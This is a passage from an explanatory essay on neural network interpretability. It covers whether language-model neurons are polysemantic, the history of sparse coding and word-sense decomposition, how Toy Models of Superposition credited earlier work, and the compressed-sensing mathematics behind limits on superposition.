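Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped write *Zoom In* in 2020, argued in October 2026 that most neurons are understandable after all. The main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and counts "poles" rather than neurons.

Poles arise because many recent models use gated neurons. If z is the layer's input, such a neuron computes

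a = SiLU(g · z) × (u · z)

where g and u are two sets of incoming weights and SiLU(x) = x · sigmoid(x) is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can have either sign, so a can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations as two separate poles.

Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The model, the tools and the definition all changed, so the increase can't be credited to better models alone.

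Cammarata's count includes weak activations as well as strong ones. A neuron for Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the toy models, by contrast, the weaker features were unrelated to the main one. If these examples are typical, the 2022 picture was right about the range of activations but wrong about which features produce the weaker ones.

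Some of the contexts a neuron responds to look unrelated until one follows the neuron through training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, and thinks it explains most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains. The mechanism is plausible, and researchers can examine it using training checkpoints. But a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. The explanation would be stronger if people shown mismatched pairs of contexts, taken from different neurons, rarely found a connection between them.

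Counting poles also means that the 90% figure does not rule out superposition. If a neuron's positive activations represent one feature and its negative activations represent an unrelated one, both poles count as clean, but the two features would form an antipodal pair, as in the storage experiments. A layer could have only clean poles and still hold up to twice as many features as it has neurons.

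Cammarata also has an argument from vision models that doesn't depend on poles. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. The improved network had no more neurons, so a shortage of them can't fully explain why the original ones were hard to interpret. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. This is more like the correlated features in the storage experiments, which merged when the network had too little room, than like a dog neuron that also responds to cars.

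*Zoom In* had assumed that later layers recovered the car feature from the dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same shape. This removes the original example, but not the toy results or the later evidence from token weights.

### Judging a neuron by its connections

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave a more technical account of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router selects a few blocks of neurons for each token. They traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron to fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Two contexts that look different can belong to one mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one far more important than the rest.

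They also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test, since even a vague description such as "something about law" would rule out most random passages. In a harder test, they removed a neuron, and activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that the test could have repaired. In another harder test, agents could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

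Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In one of their examples, most of the neuron's activations are for Colorado and a few are for Tornado. This fits the prediction that rare features share neurons, but testing it would require a large sample of features with known frequencies.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked mainly at what neurons write to the residual stream. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so they could translate that vector into the tokens it promotes. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

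One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this measure gives a cleaner result. It promotes "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has a single meaning, which an automatic description of when it fires did not capture, but someone looking only at its inputs would call it polysemantic.

The result is evidence against language models having some of the sharing seen in the toy models, where a shared neuron usually wrote to the outputs of all its features. If language models did this often, many output vectors should contain two obvious concepts. But a vector with one large component and many faint ones could still look like a single concept.

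Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) examined the same model and decomposed the weights of individual neurons. They had noticed that neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis when their weights are projected onto the vocabulary, because a few tokens stand out from thousands of others. Their method, ROTATE, searches for rotations of a neuron's weights that maximize this kurtosis, without using any text or running the model. The resulting directions, which they call vocabulary channels, are sparse and interpretable, and one neuron can have several. This suggests that the most obvious reading of a neuron's weights can miss other interpretable content, although finding a channel doesn't establish how much the model uses it.

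### How many neurons a token needs

The claim that neurons are sparse rests partly on an experiment in which Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token. The loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss starts at 2 nats, that is an increase of about 0.06 nats, roughly six times the difference that the SoLU researchers had equated with a 5% change in model size. Their conversion came from different models, so the comparison is rough, but the weak activations probably improve the model's predictions somewhat.

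inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of ordinary dense models, the required share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons nevertheless increased.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
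|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A model seems unlikely to need 286,000 separate pieces of information about one token. Many of these neurons may be redundant, or may make small contributions that matter only together. Either possibility makes it less likely that a person could explain a whole prediction by reading a short list of neurons, though neither makes an individual neuron polysemantic.

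The finding that 200 neurons sufficed for subject-verb agreement doesn't conflict with these figures. Arora and colleagues studied a choice between two forms of a verb and replaced the remaining neurons with their averages. The later tests measured how well models predicted ordinary text and set the remaining neurons to zero, which also removes any constant contribution from those neurons.

inneratom-ai also questioned the choice of a mixture-of-experts model. In that model, the experiment had left one expert, which is always active, untouched. Counting it raises the share of active neurons that the rule keeps from about 8% to about 18%. Neurons in experts can also look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other models of this type, sorting tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai had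 not tried this on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

Average loss can hide large errors on rare tokens. If removing weak activations added 5 nats to the loss on one token in 1,000, the average would rise by only 0.005 nats. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argued that the choice of prompts for testing a description matters because interpretability researchers originally hoped to explain and anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

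### Superposition with clean neurons

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues showed this with extremely sparse models, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also argues for it. A network can also have superposition while nearly every neuron appears to respond to only one feature.

Suppose a layer has 20 neurons, and each responds with 1 to its own main feature. A rare 21st feature activates all 20 neurons at 0.3. A later unit that sums the activations and subtracts 1 gives 6 − 1 = 5 for the rare feature and 0 for any main feature on its own. Units that read single neurons can ignore the rare feature by subtracting 0.3. The layer represents 21 features in 20 dimensions, yet each neuron's strongest activations all occur when its main feature is present. A test that keeps only the strongest neurons on each token would also lose the rare feature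 whenever enough other neurons were active.

A high proportion of clean neurons contradicts the claim that most neurons are polysemantic, but it doesn't rule out superposition. It does make arbitrary superposition, in which neurons that detect dogs also help represent a car, a less natural explanation for what researchers see in MLP layers.

Information can also be spread over several neurons without superposition. Ten neurons for shapes and ten for colours can represent 100 coloured shapes, with "red" and "square" together representing a red square. Each neuron contributes a recognisable part of the whole. In the 21-feature example, by contrast, the neurons mainly represent things unrelated to the rare feature. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts favours the kind of composition in the coloured-shapes example. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those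 neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposed answering the question separately for the residual stream and the neurons. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because using it in both places would create too much interference and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into separate components, which yielded fewer active MLP components than neurons. This division fits the evidence from token weights and the readable neurons better than a single answer for the whole network. The component count would be too low, though, if the method missed rare components.

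Researchers who use feature dictionaries have not abandoned them. In August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner and colleagues still described neurons as polysemantic, with each contributing to several features in ways that depend on context. They found that weights between features were generally easier to interpret than weights between neurons. They also admitted that their transcoder contained several polysemantic features, and Arora and colleagues criticize learned dictionaries more broadly for the same problem. Turner and colleagues' model had only 1,024 MLP neurons, so both sides could be right about the models they studied.

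A dictionary might also capture combinations that no single neuron represents well. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, provide some evidence that such combinations matter. When they used neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For changing a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. We can't tell from these comparisons whether an autoencoder would find the missing combinations, because the classifiers learned from labels and an autoencoder has none.

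## Word senses and sparse coding: a source credited unevenly

More than six years before *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers were already splitting vectors into sparse sums of learned directions, using more directions than the vectors had dimensions. The vectors were word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed list of numbers, and the puzzle was what happens to a word with several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed that the meanings are simply added together. (Sanjeev Arora, the first author, is not the Arora of the 2026 study of neuron circuits.)

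### One vector for every meaning of "tie"

Methods such as word2vec and GloVe compute a word's vector from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. "Tie" can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but these methods treat every occurrence as the same word. Suppose someone labelled each occurrence by hand as tie1, tie2 or tie3 and trained a separate vector for each. The claim is that the ordinary vector is close to a weighted sum of these:

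v_tie ≈ α₁v_tie1 + α₂v_tie2 + α₃v_tie3 + …

Each weight is the share of occurrences with that meaning. If three quarters of the uses of "tie" concern clothing and one quarter concern sports matches, and the two senses have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), then "tie" has the vector (0.75, 0.25). Its cosine similarity, the dot product after rescaling both vectors to length 1, is 0.95 with the clothing sense and 0.32 with the match sense. A meaning that made up 2% of uses would contribute only 0.02 and be hard to tell from noise.

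Arora and colleagues derived this from a simple model of how text arises. Each short window of text has a topic, which they represent by a vector c and call a discourse. A word is more likely to appear if its vector points in a similar direction:

Pr(w | c) ∝ exp(c · v_w)

The model draws c from a Gaussian with covariance Σ and then draws n words independently. Someone who knows only that the window contains w would estimate its topic as (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹v_w, where I is the identity matrix. Someone who knows all n words would multiply the sum of their vectors by (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹. Averaged over every window that contains w, the second estimate must equal the first. Rearranging gives

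v_w ≈ A · (average word vector in windows containing w)

where the matrix A is the same for every word. If three quarters of the windows containing "tie" are about clothing, the average is three quarters of the clothing average plus one quarter of the match average, and multiplying by A preserves those proportions.

The vector for "tie" is a sum because one vector has to cover every context in which the word appears, even though a single use rarely has two meanings at once. In the 2022 toy models, by contrast, the sum arises because several features are active on the same input.

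Real text doesn't follow the model exactly, so the researchers tested it by fitting A on two thirds of the words and using it to predict the GloVe vectors of the rest. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with about 0.58 without A.

They also merged random pairs of words into made-up words and trained new vectors for them. The two "senses" of each made-up word already had vectors. With 10 pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained and predicted vectors was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.75 to 0.77. This test is the most convincing because the correct answer is known in advance, as in the toy models.

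For real senses, they approximated each sense's vector from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a dictionary database. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76. In 300 dimensions, the similarity between a random vector and a space spanned by three others would be only about 0.1.

### Finding the senses without labels

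Even if we know that a vector is a sum, we cannot tell from the vector alone which directions were added. Suppose there is also a direction for electrical cables, (0.8, 0.6). The vector (0.75, 0.25) is 0.75 of clothing plus 0.25 of matches, but it is also about 0.42 of clothing plus 0.42 of cables.

Arora and colleagues therefore decomposed all the words together, with one shared set of directions:

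v_w = Σⱼ α_wj dⱼ + error

At most five of the weights α_wj can be non-zero for any word. Because there are far fewer directions than words, each direction must be useful for many words. A clothing direction must also help to reconstruct "shoe" and "jacket", which makes it easier to identify. For this sparse coding problem they used k-SVD, an algorithm that alternates between choosing the weights for fixed directions and improving the directions for fixed weights.

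They called the directions "atoms of discourse" and settled on about 2,000 of them for 300-dimensional vectors. To choose that number, they ran the algorithm from several random starting points. Most atoms from one run had a close match in another, and merging two sets left about as many atoms as before. They discarded around 100 that seemed meaningless. The algorithm assigned these five atoms to "tie":

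| Some of the nearest words | Apparent topic |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | Clothing |
| season, teams, winning | Sports leagues |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | Close or drawn matches |
| wires, cables, wiring | Electrical wiring |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | Opera |

The opera atom looks like a mistake, and Arora and colleagues acknowledged that the last one or two atoms were often wrong.

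They used the phrase "linear superposition" for the sum of a word's senses, but that sum need not involve superposition as the term has been used since 2022, because three senses fit easily into 300 dimensions. The dictionary as a whole comes much closer to the later usage, because it has nearly seven atoms for every dimension. The researchers chose its size, although agreement between runs suggests the choice was not arbitrary.

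To see whether the atoms were useful, they tested them on a standard benchmark, the word-sense task of SemEval 2010. A program receives about 40 short texts that use the same word and must group them by the word's meaning. One score, the F-score, tends to be higher when the program makes few groups, while the other, the V-measure, tends to be higher when it makes many. The comparison included earlier methods by Huang, Neelakantan and Mu, each with colleagues.

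| Method | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | 10.60 | 38.05 |
| Neelakantan | 9.00 | 47.26 |
| Mu, 2 groups | 7.30 | 57.14 |
| Mu, 5 groups | 14.50 | 44.07 |
| Atoms, 2 groups | 6.1 | 58.55 |
| Atoms, 4 groups | 9.9 | 51.85 |
| Atoms, 5 groups | 11.5 | 46.38 |

The atoms beat Neelakantan's method on both F-score and V-measure with four groups, and Huang's with five. Compared with Mu's method, they had a higher F-score but a lower V-measure with both two and five groups. (The paper's text reverses this for two groups, apparently by mistake.) So the method was competitive with earlier ones but not clearly the best.

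Arora and colleagues also devised a test they called a police lineup, using 200 words with a total of 704 senses. They represented each sense with eight related words, including "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave" for the animal sense of "bat". The program had to pick a word's real senses out of 20 candidates. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the real senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well. The program used the full word vectors as well as the atoms, because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in a dictionary.

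### From word vectors to deeper networks

In 2016 Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other kinds of network in a blog post, *Decoding The Thought Vector*. In these networks, an encoder compresses an input into a short vector and a decoder turns that vector into an output. Other researchers had found directions in such vectors with recognisable meanings, such as one that makes a face smile. From this, Goh reasoned that the whole vector might be a sparse sum of meaningful directions. Goh explained that such sums can draw on more directions than the vector has dimensions, and cited Arora and colleagues for evidence of this structure in word2vec.

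Goh first applied k-SVD to a network that reconstructs photographs of faces, and found atoms for head angle, lighting, facial hair and expressions. The second network, NeuralTalk2, writes captions for photographs. Its caption for one picture described computer equipment but omitted the Lego figures. The picture's vector contained an atom for keyboards and another for skateboarders, and Goh took the skateboarder atom to represent the figures. The encoder had apparently captured information about the figures that the decoder left out of the caption.

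The evidence is mostly selected examples, and some are puzzling. For example, adding an atom that seemed to mean "a group of" turned airplanes into knives. Goh asked whether sparse coding is the true model of these vectors or only an approximation, and whether the structure comes from the network or the data.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to BERT, a 12-layer transformer. They described each layer's output, a vector of 768 numbers, as a sparse sum of "transformer factors" with non-negative weights. Each layer adds to the output of the one before, so they expected information from early layers to persist and learned one dictionary for all the layers. They had also looked at individual coordinates and found no clear meanings in them. Nine months later, Elhage and colleagues defined the privileged basis and explained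 why one should not expect these coordinates to have clear meanings.

One of the factors responded to "left" when it meant "departed". At the start of BERT, it was about equally active for the verb and for other uses of the word. By layer 2 it was more active for the verb, and by layer 4 its strength alone nearly separated these meanings, which a fixed word vector would have added together.

Yun and colleagues tested this on text with hand-labelled parts of speech. The F1 score combines the share of a program's positive answers that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.

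| Way of recognising "left" as a verb | F1 score |
|---|---|
| An older part-of-speech tagger | 94.1% |
| BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech | 96.3% |
| The strength of one factor at layer 4 | 96.5% |

The 0.2-point difference from the fine-tuned model is too small to matter. The single-factor classifier also used labels, although the factor itself was learned without them. Strikingly, one direction carried almost all the information needed for this distinction.

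Other factors responded to patterns few people would have thought to look for. One detected measurements followed by a conversion, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples matched this pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10.

Yun and colleagues tested a factor that detected runs of adjectives by altering a sentence and measuring the factor's response. The original sentence scored 9.5. Replacing the adjectives with negative ones lowered the score to 8.2, hiding most of them lowered it to 5.3, and an unrelated sentence scored 0. But for most factors they looked only at the strongest activations, the same weakness as in the later SoLU ratings. They also did not test whether removing a factor changed BERT's predictions.

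### What the documents credit

*Zoom In* gave no source for superposition, but the idea could have come from research on sparse coding. Goh co-wrote the paper, and it thanked Olshausen, who later worked with Yun on the transformer dictionary. Neither fact establishes that it did. The shared word is also weak evidence, because "superposition" is an ordinary physics term for adding things together.

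In the preprint of *Toy Models of Superposition* dated 21 September 2022, a week after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition was not new, and cited *Zoom In* and *Softmax Linear Units* as interpretability papers that had speculated about it. In the section on related work, they named two separate origins of the idea: the attempt to explain polysemantic neurons, and *Superposition of many models into one* (2019), by Brian Cheung and colleagues, including Olshausen.

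Cheung and colleagues wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, so they asked whether one set of weights could hold several independent models. Arora and colleagues had described directions added together inside a single vector, which is much closer to the subject of the toy models than the superposition of whole models. Yet the preprint's 57 references do not include Arora and colleagues' paper, Goh's post on thought vectors or Yun and colleagues' work on BERT.

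Elhage and colleagues later revised the web version:

| Subject | Preprint of 21 September 2022 | Later web version |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Absent | The earliest reference the authors know of |
| Goh's post | Absent | Credited with extending the idea to other embeddings |
| Cheung and colleagues | One of two origins | A "slightly different idea" |
| Sparse coding in related work | No separate part | A separate part |

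The web version also relates Cheung's idea to the toy models. The features of one stored model tend to be active together, so the stored models resemble the correlated sets of features that Elhage and colleagues packed into a shared space. In the acknowledgements, they thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out related work that they had missed.

The revision also changed how the paper described its own contribution. The preprint had presented it as a direct demonstration that superposition occurs. The web version adds that, in the toy models, sparse structure in superposition is the "ground truth" and not just a useful interpretation after the fact. This is a fair account of the contribution, because Arora, Goh and Yun had each found sparse sums that people could interpret but, apart from Arora's merged words, had no independent record of what the vectors contained.

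It is harder to establish when *Softmax Linear Units* first credited the earlier work. On its web page, dated 27 June 2022, Elhage and colleagues credit Arora and colleagues with introducing closely related ideas and Goh with elaborating on them. If that paragraph was there in June, members of the team knew about the earlier work and still left it out of the September preprint. But the page also contains later additions, including one in the same section that refers to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Unlike the additions about later work, the paragraph on Arora has no label, which slightly favours the earlier date, but confirming it would require a copy of the page from that summer.

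The omission matters more for the history of the idea than for the toy experiments. By early 2021, researchers had used sparse coding to find meaningful directions in word embeddings, image networks and a transformer. They had not worked out when training would favour storing extra features, how a ReLU reduces interference, or why some features get their own neurons. The 2022 experiments addressed those questions with invented features and did not use Arora's model of text or k-SVD. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Olah suggested the toy model and Elhage ran the first experiments. The work on word senses may have influenced the experiments indirectly through Goh, especially as Goh also commented on a draft, but no influence is visible in their design.

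The earlier work was more useful for the next step, finding features in a trained model. The preprint called this a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem, but only the web version mentions that others had already tried it on a network's vectors.

### Recovering features with an autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues expected sparse coding to be difficult to apply to large language models. It might require decomposing a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into a thousand or more times as many features as neurons, without knowing the right number of features in advance. Training a model to have less superposition at least discourages interference, while an analysis after training has to cope with whatever interference is already there.

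The older algorithms are also slow, because they search for each vector's best weights. Yun and colleagues needed about 1,000 steps for a batch of 200 vectors. A sparse autoencoder instead learns to calculate the weights in a single pass, which makes it more practical for billions of activations.

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, researchers at the AI company Conjecture, tried this method. They describe the work in a comment that Elhage and colleagues include in the web version. They first made up a set of features and generated data from sparse combinations of them. An autoencoder with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty learned directions almost identical to those of the features. This showed that the method can work when the data are sparse sums, but could not show that a language model's activations have that form.

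They also looked for ways to estimate the number of features, which is unknown in a real model. They counted autoencoder units that never activated, examined the loss, and compared the features learned by autoencoders of different sizes. All three methods seemed promising on the invented data. The third method resembles how Arora and colleagues chose 2,000 atoms, by checking which ones reappeared in separate runs.

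The results on a small language model were inconclusive. Sharkey and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders were too small or had trained too briefly. Later results make that explanation plausible. A follow-up by other researchers, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, compared directions learned by sparse coding in a language model with single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, and sparse coding did best. Bricken and colleagues also succeeded in 2023 with much larger dictionaries.

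## Compressed sensing: mathematics borrowed openly

Sparse coding finds the directions that make up a set of vectors. Compressed sensing solves an easier problem, in which the directions are known and only their strengths are missing. In the introduction to the September 2022 preprint of *Toy Models of Superposition*, which left out the work on word senses, Elhage and colleagues described superposition as very closely related to compressed sensing and cited David Donoho's 2006 paper of that name.

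### Recovering a sparse vector from a few measurements

Suppose x is a vector of n numbers, at most k of which are non-zero. We see only m measurements of x, each a weighted sum of its entries. Together they form the vector y = Ax, where A is a known matrix with m rows and n columns. If m is smaller than n, many different vectors fit the same measurements.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. They represent red, green and blue by three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and mix colours by adding the arrows. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) maps to the same point as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal amounts of all three colours cancel out. Someone who knows that at most two of the three colours are present can rule out the salmon.

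One could use this knowledge by searching for the solution with the fewest non-zero entries. But as Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, explain, that seems to require trying every possible subset of columns, which takes exponentially long. They instead minimise the sum of absolute values:

minimise Σᵢ |xᵢ| subject to Ax = y

Standard methods solve this problem efficiently. The dark red has a total of ⅓ and the salmon 2⅓. Every other solution also has a total above ⅓, so they return the dark red.

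Whether this works in general depends on A. Candes and Tao's condition, now called the restricted isometry property, is that A roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector, although it can't do so for all vectors. For each number s, they define δₛ as the smallest value for which

(1 − δₛ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖x‖²

holds for every x with at most s non-zero entries. If δₛ is zero, any s columns of A are orthogonal and have length 1.

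If δ₂ₖ is less than 1, two different vectors with k non-zero entries each can't have the same measurements. If they did, A would send their difference, which has at most 2k non-zero entries, to zero, and that would violate the left-hand inequality. The answer is therefore unique, but this argument doesn't give a quick way to find it. Candes and Tao proved that minimising the sum of absolute values finds it exactly if δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ < 1/4.

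A matrix of random Gaussian numbers satisfies the condition with overwhelming probability when k is small enough, so nobody has to design one. The 2004 proof's bound on k is very conservative. With half as many measurements as entries, it covers vectors in which up to 0.023% of the entries are non-zero, while recovery in the paper's experiments worked up to about 17%. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) also covered vectors with no exact zeros, provided that their entries shrink quickly when sorted by size. Recovery is then very accurate but not exact.

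In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) credit Candes, Tao, Donoho and Justin Romberg with the classical result that a number of measurements proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to recover every n-dimensional vector with k non-zero entries. For fixed k, the number of measurements grows only with the logarithm of n.

### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

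Elhage and colleagues also cited the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result that one can map n points into a space whose dimension is proportional to log n while changing the distances between them only slightly. Mapping n perpendicular vectors this way gives n nearly perpendicular vectors in a much smaller space.

Garg and colleagues give a short proof of the version that matters for superposition. Set every coordinate of every direction to 1/√m or −1/√m at random. The dot product of two directions is then an average of m random signs, and the probability that it is larger than μ in either direction is at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If n² exp(−mμ²/2) is less than 1, at least one choice of signs therefore keeps every overlap within μ. Rearranging gives

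n < exp(mμ²/4)

For overlaps of up to 0.1, this guarantees 72 billion directions in 10,000 dimensions but only 12 in 1,000 dimensions, where 1,000 directions could be exactly orthogonal. The guaranteed number grows exponentially, but it becomes useful only once mμ² (the number of dimensions times the squared maximum overlap) is fairly large. The true maximum may be higher, though a theorem by Noga Alon shows that random directions are close to the best possible as the number of dimensions grows.

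The lemma also concerns only pairs of directions. If 50 features are active together, overlaps of 0.1 can add up to a false signal of 5 on a feature that should be zero. A limit on the number of usable features therefore has to account for how many are active at once, as the limits from compressed sensing do.

### Decoding with the transpose of W

The 2022 storage model compresses its features with a matrix W and decodes them with the transpose of W. Elhage and colleagues chose the transpose mainly to avoid ambiguity about which direction represents a feature, and noted that it worked. In a footnote they also drew on compressed sensing, saying they expected W to be "almost orthonormal" in Candes and Tao's sense. When a square matrix is exactly orthonormal, meaning its columns are perpendicular and have length 1, its transpose is its inverse.

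The restricted isometry property makes this intuition exact. Suppose δ₅ is 0.1 and four features are active at full strength, so x has length 2. By Candes and Tao's inequalities, decoding with the transpose then produces a false signal of at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on any inactive feature. A small negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove this signal.

The trained networks often lacked this property. Two features in an antipodal pair cancel when both are active at the same strength, so W sends a vector with two non-zero entries to zero, and δ₂ is at least 1. Similarly, if the network ignores a feature, δ₁ is at least 1. The intuition from compressed sensing explains why the transpose is a reasonable decoder, but it does not explain the arrangements that training produced.

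Part of the reason is that the two fields measure overlap differently. Compressed sensing often uses coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions, whereas the interference term in the linear model adds up all the squared overlaps. In a footnote to the web version, Elhage and colleagues compare the two:

interference: Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

coherence: maxᵢ≠ⱼ |Wᵢ·Wⱼ|

These can give opposite rankings of the same two arrangements. For example, six directions of length 1 in three dimensions can form three antipodal pairs at right angles to each other. They can also lie along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, where any two directions have an overlap of 0.45 or −0.45.

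| Arrangement | Sum of squared overlaps | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Three antipodal pairs | 6 | 1 |
| Icosahedron | 6 | 0.45 |

No six directions in three dimensions have a lower coherence than the icosahedron's. Coherence ignores the sign of an overlap, so by this measure three antipodal pairs are as bad as two features with identical directions. For the linear model, the icosahedron and the antipodal pairs are equally good. With a ReLU and very rare features, the antipodal pairs work better, because all their interference is negative and the icosahedron must have some positive overlaps. Coherence is therefore a poor guide to the geometry of the ReLU model.

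A network can also read a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6), an overlap of 0.8. Reading "cat" with (1, −1.33) gives 1 for the cat direction and 0 for the happy one. Garg and colleagues proved that the directions representing different features can even be almost parallel while every feature remains readable, but this requires long vectors. When all the representing and reading vectors have lengths close to 1, each feature's two vectors must be nearly the same, which supports the 2022 choice to use one direction for both.

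### From sparse vectors to a limit on features

If recovery is impossible below a certain number of measurements, then a space with that number of dimensions can hold only so many features. Elhage and colleagues used compressed sensing in this way to put an upper limit on superposition. They started from the requirement

m = Ω(k log(n/k))

where Ω means that m must be at least some constant times the expression in brackets. In the toy model, each feature is active with probability p, so about k = pn features are active on a typical input. Substituting this gives

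k log(n/k) = pn log(1/p) = −np log p

For n = 1,000 features, with natural logarithms and leaving out the constant, this comes to about 46 dimensions at p = 0.01 and about 230 at p = 0.1. These figures are somewhat low because they use the average for k. At p = 0.01 the average input has 10 active features, but covering nearly all inputs means allowing for about 20, which raises 46 to 78.

Under the k log(n/k) bound, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions only if k stays the same as features are added. At a fixed density, k grows in proportion to the number of features.

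| Features | Dimensions if 10 are active | Dimensions if 1% are active |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46 | 46 |
| 1,000,000 | 115 | 46,052 |

With p fixed, the number of features is at most proportional to m. Ignoring the constant again, the limit is about 4 features per dimension at p = 0.1, 22 at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001. Elhage and colleagues welcomed the linear limit because they hoped to eliminate superposition, but they noted that it still allows far more superposition as features become rarer.

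This argument depends mainly on the assumption that density stays fixed. A larger vocabulary of features probably includes rarer ones, such as obscure people and places, and a text does not mention more people just because a model has features for more of them. If the additional features are rare enough, the average number active at once levels off and the limit is exponential. Which case is closer to language models depends on how often their features occur, which Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question.

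In an appendix, they tried to connect the bound to the toy model more rigorously. They considered a network T(x) = ReLU(W₂W₁x − b) that reproduces its sparse inputs to within a small error ε, and assumed that W₁ has the restricted isometry property. They then turned the network into a recovery algorithm:

1. Start from the measurements y = W₁x and apply the rest of the network to get an estimate of x.
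2. Keep the k largest entries of the estimate and set the others to zero.
3. Keeping those k positions, adjust the values until they reproduce y exactly.

If step 2 picks the right positions, the restricted isometry property makes x the only possible answer in step 3. Khanh Do Ba, Piotr Indyk, Eric Price and David Woodruff proved in 2010 that any such algorithm needs on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. The network's hidden layer must therefore be at least that wide.

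Step 2 works only if ε is well below the strength of the weakest active feature. The proof instead compares ε with the (k + 1)th largest entry of x, which is zero when x has k non-zero entries, so Elhage and colleagues probably meant the kth. Even with that correction, no fixed ε is small enough for every input, because feature strengths in the toy model can be arbitrarily close to zero. A network with antipodal pairs fails both assumptions, because it cannot reproduce inputs on which both members of a pair are active. The theorem therefore limits nearly perfect compression, whereas the trained networks stored more features by reproducing some inputs inaccurately.

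Elhage and colleagues were open about how far the toy model departs from the standard problem, and listed four differences:

| | Compressed sensing | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Solves an optimisation problem | Applies one linear map, a bias and a ReLU |
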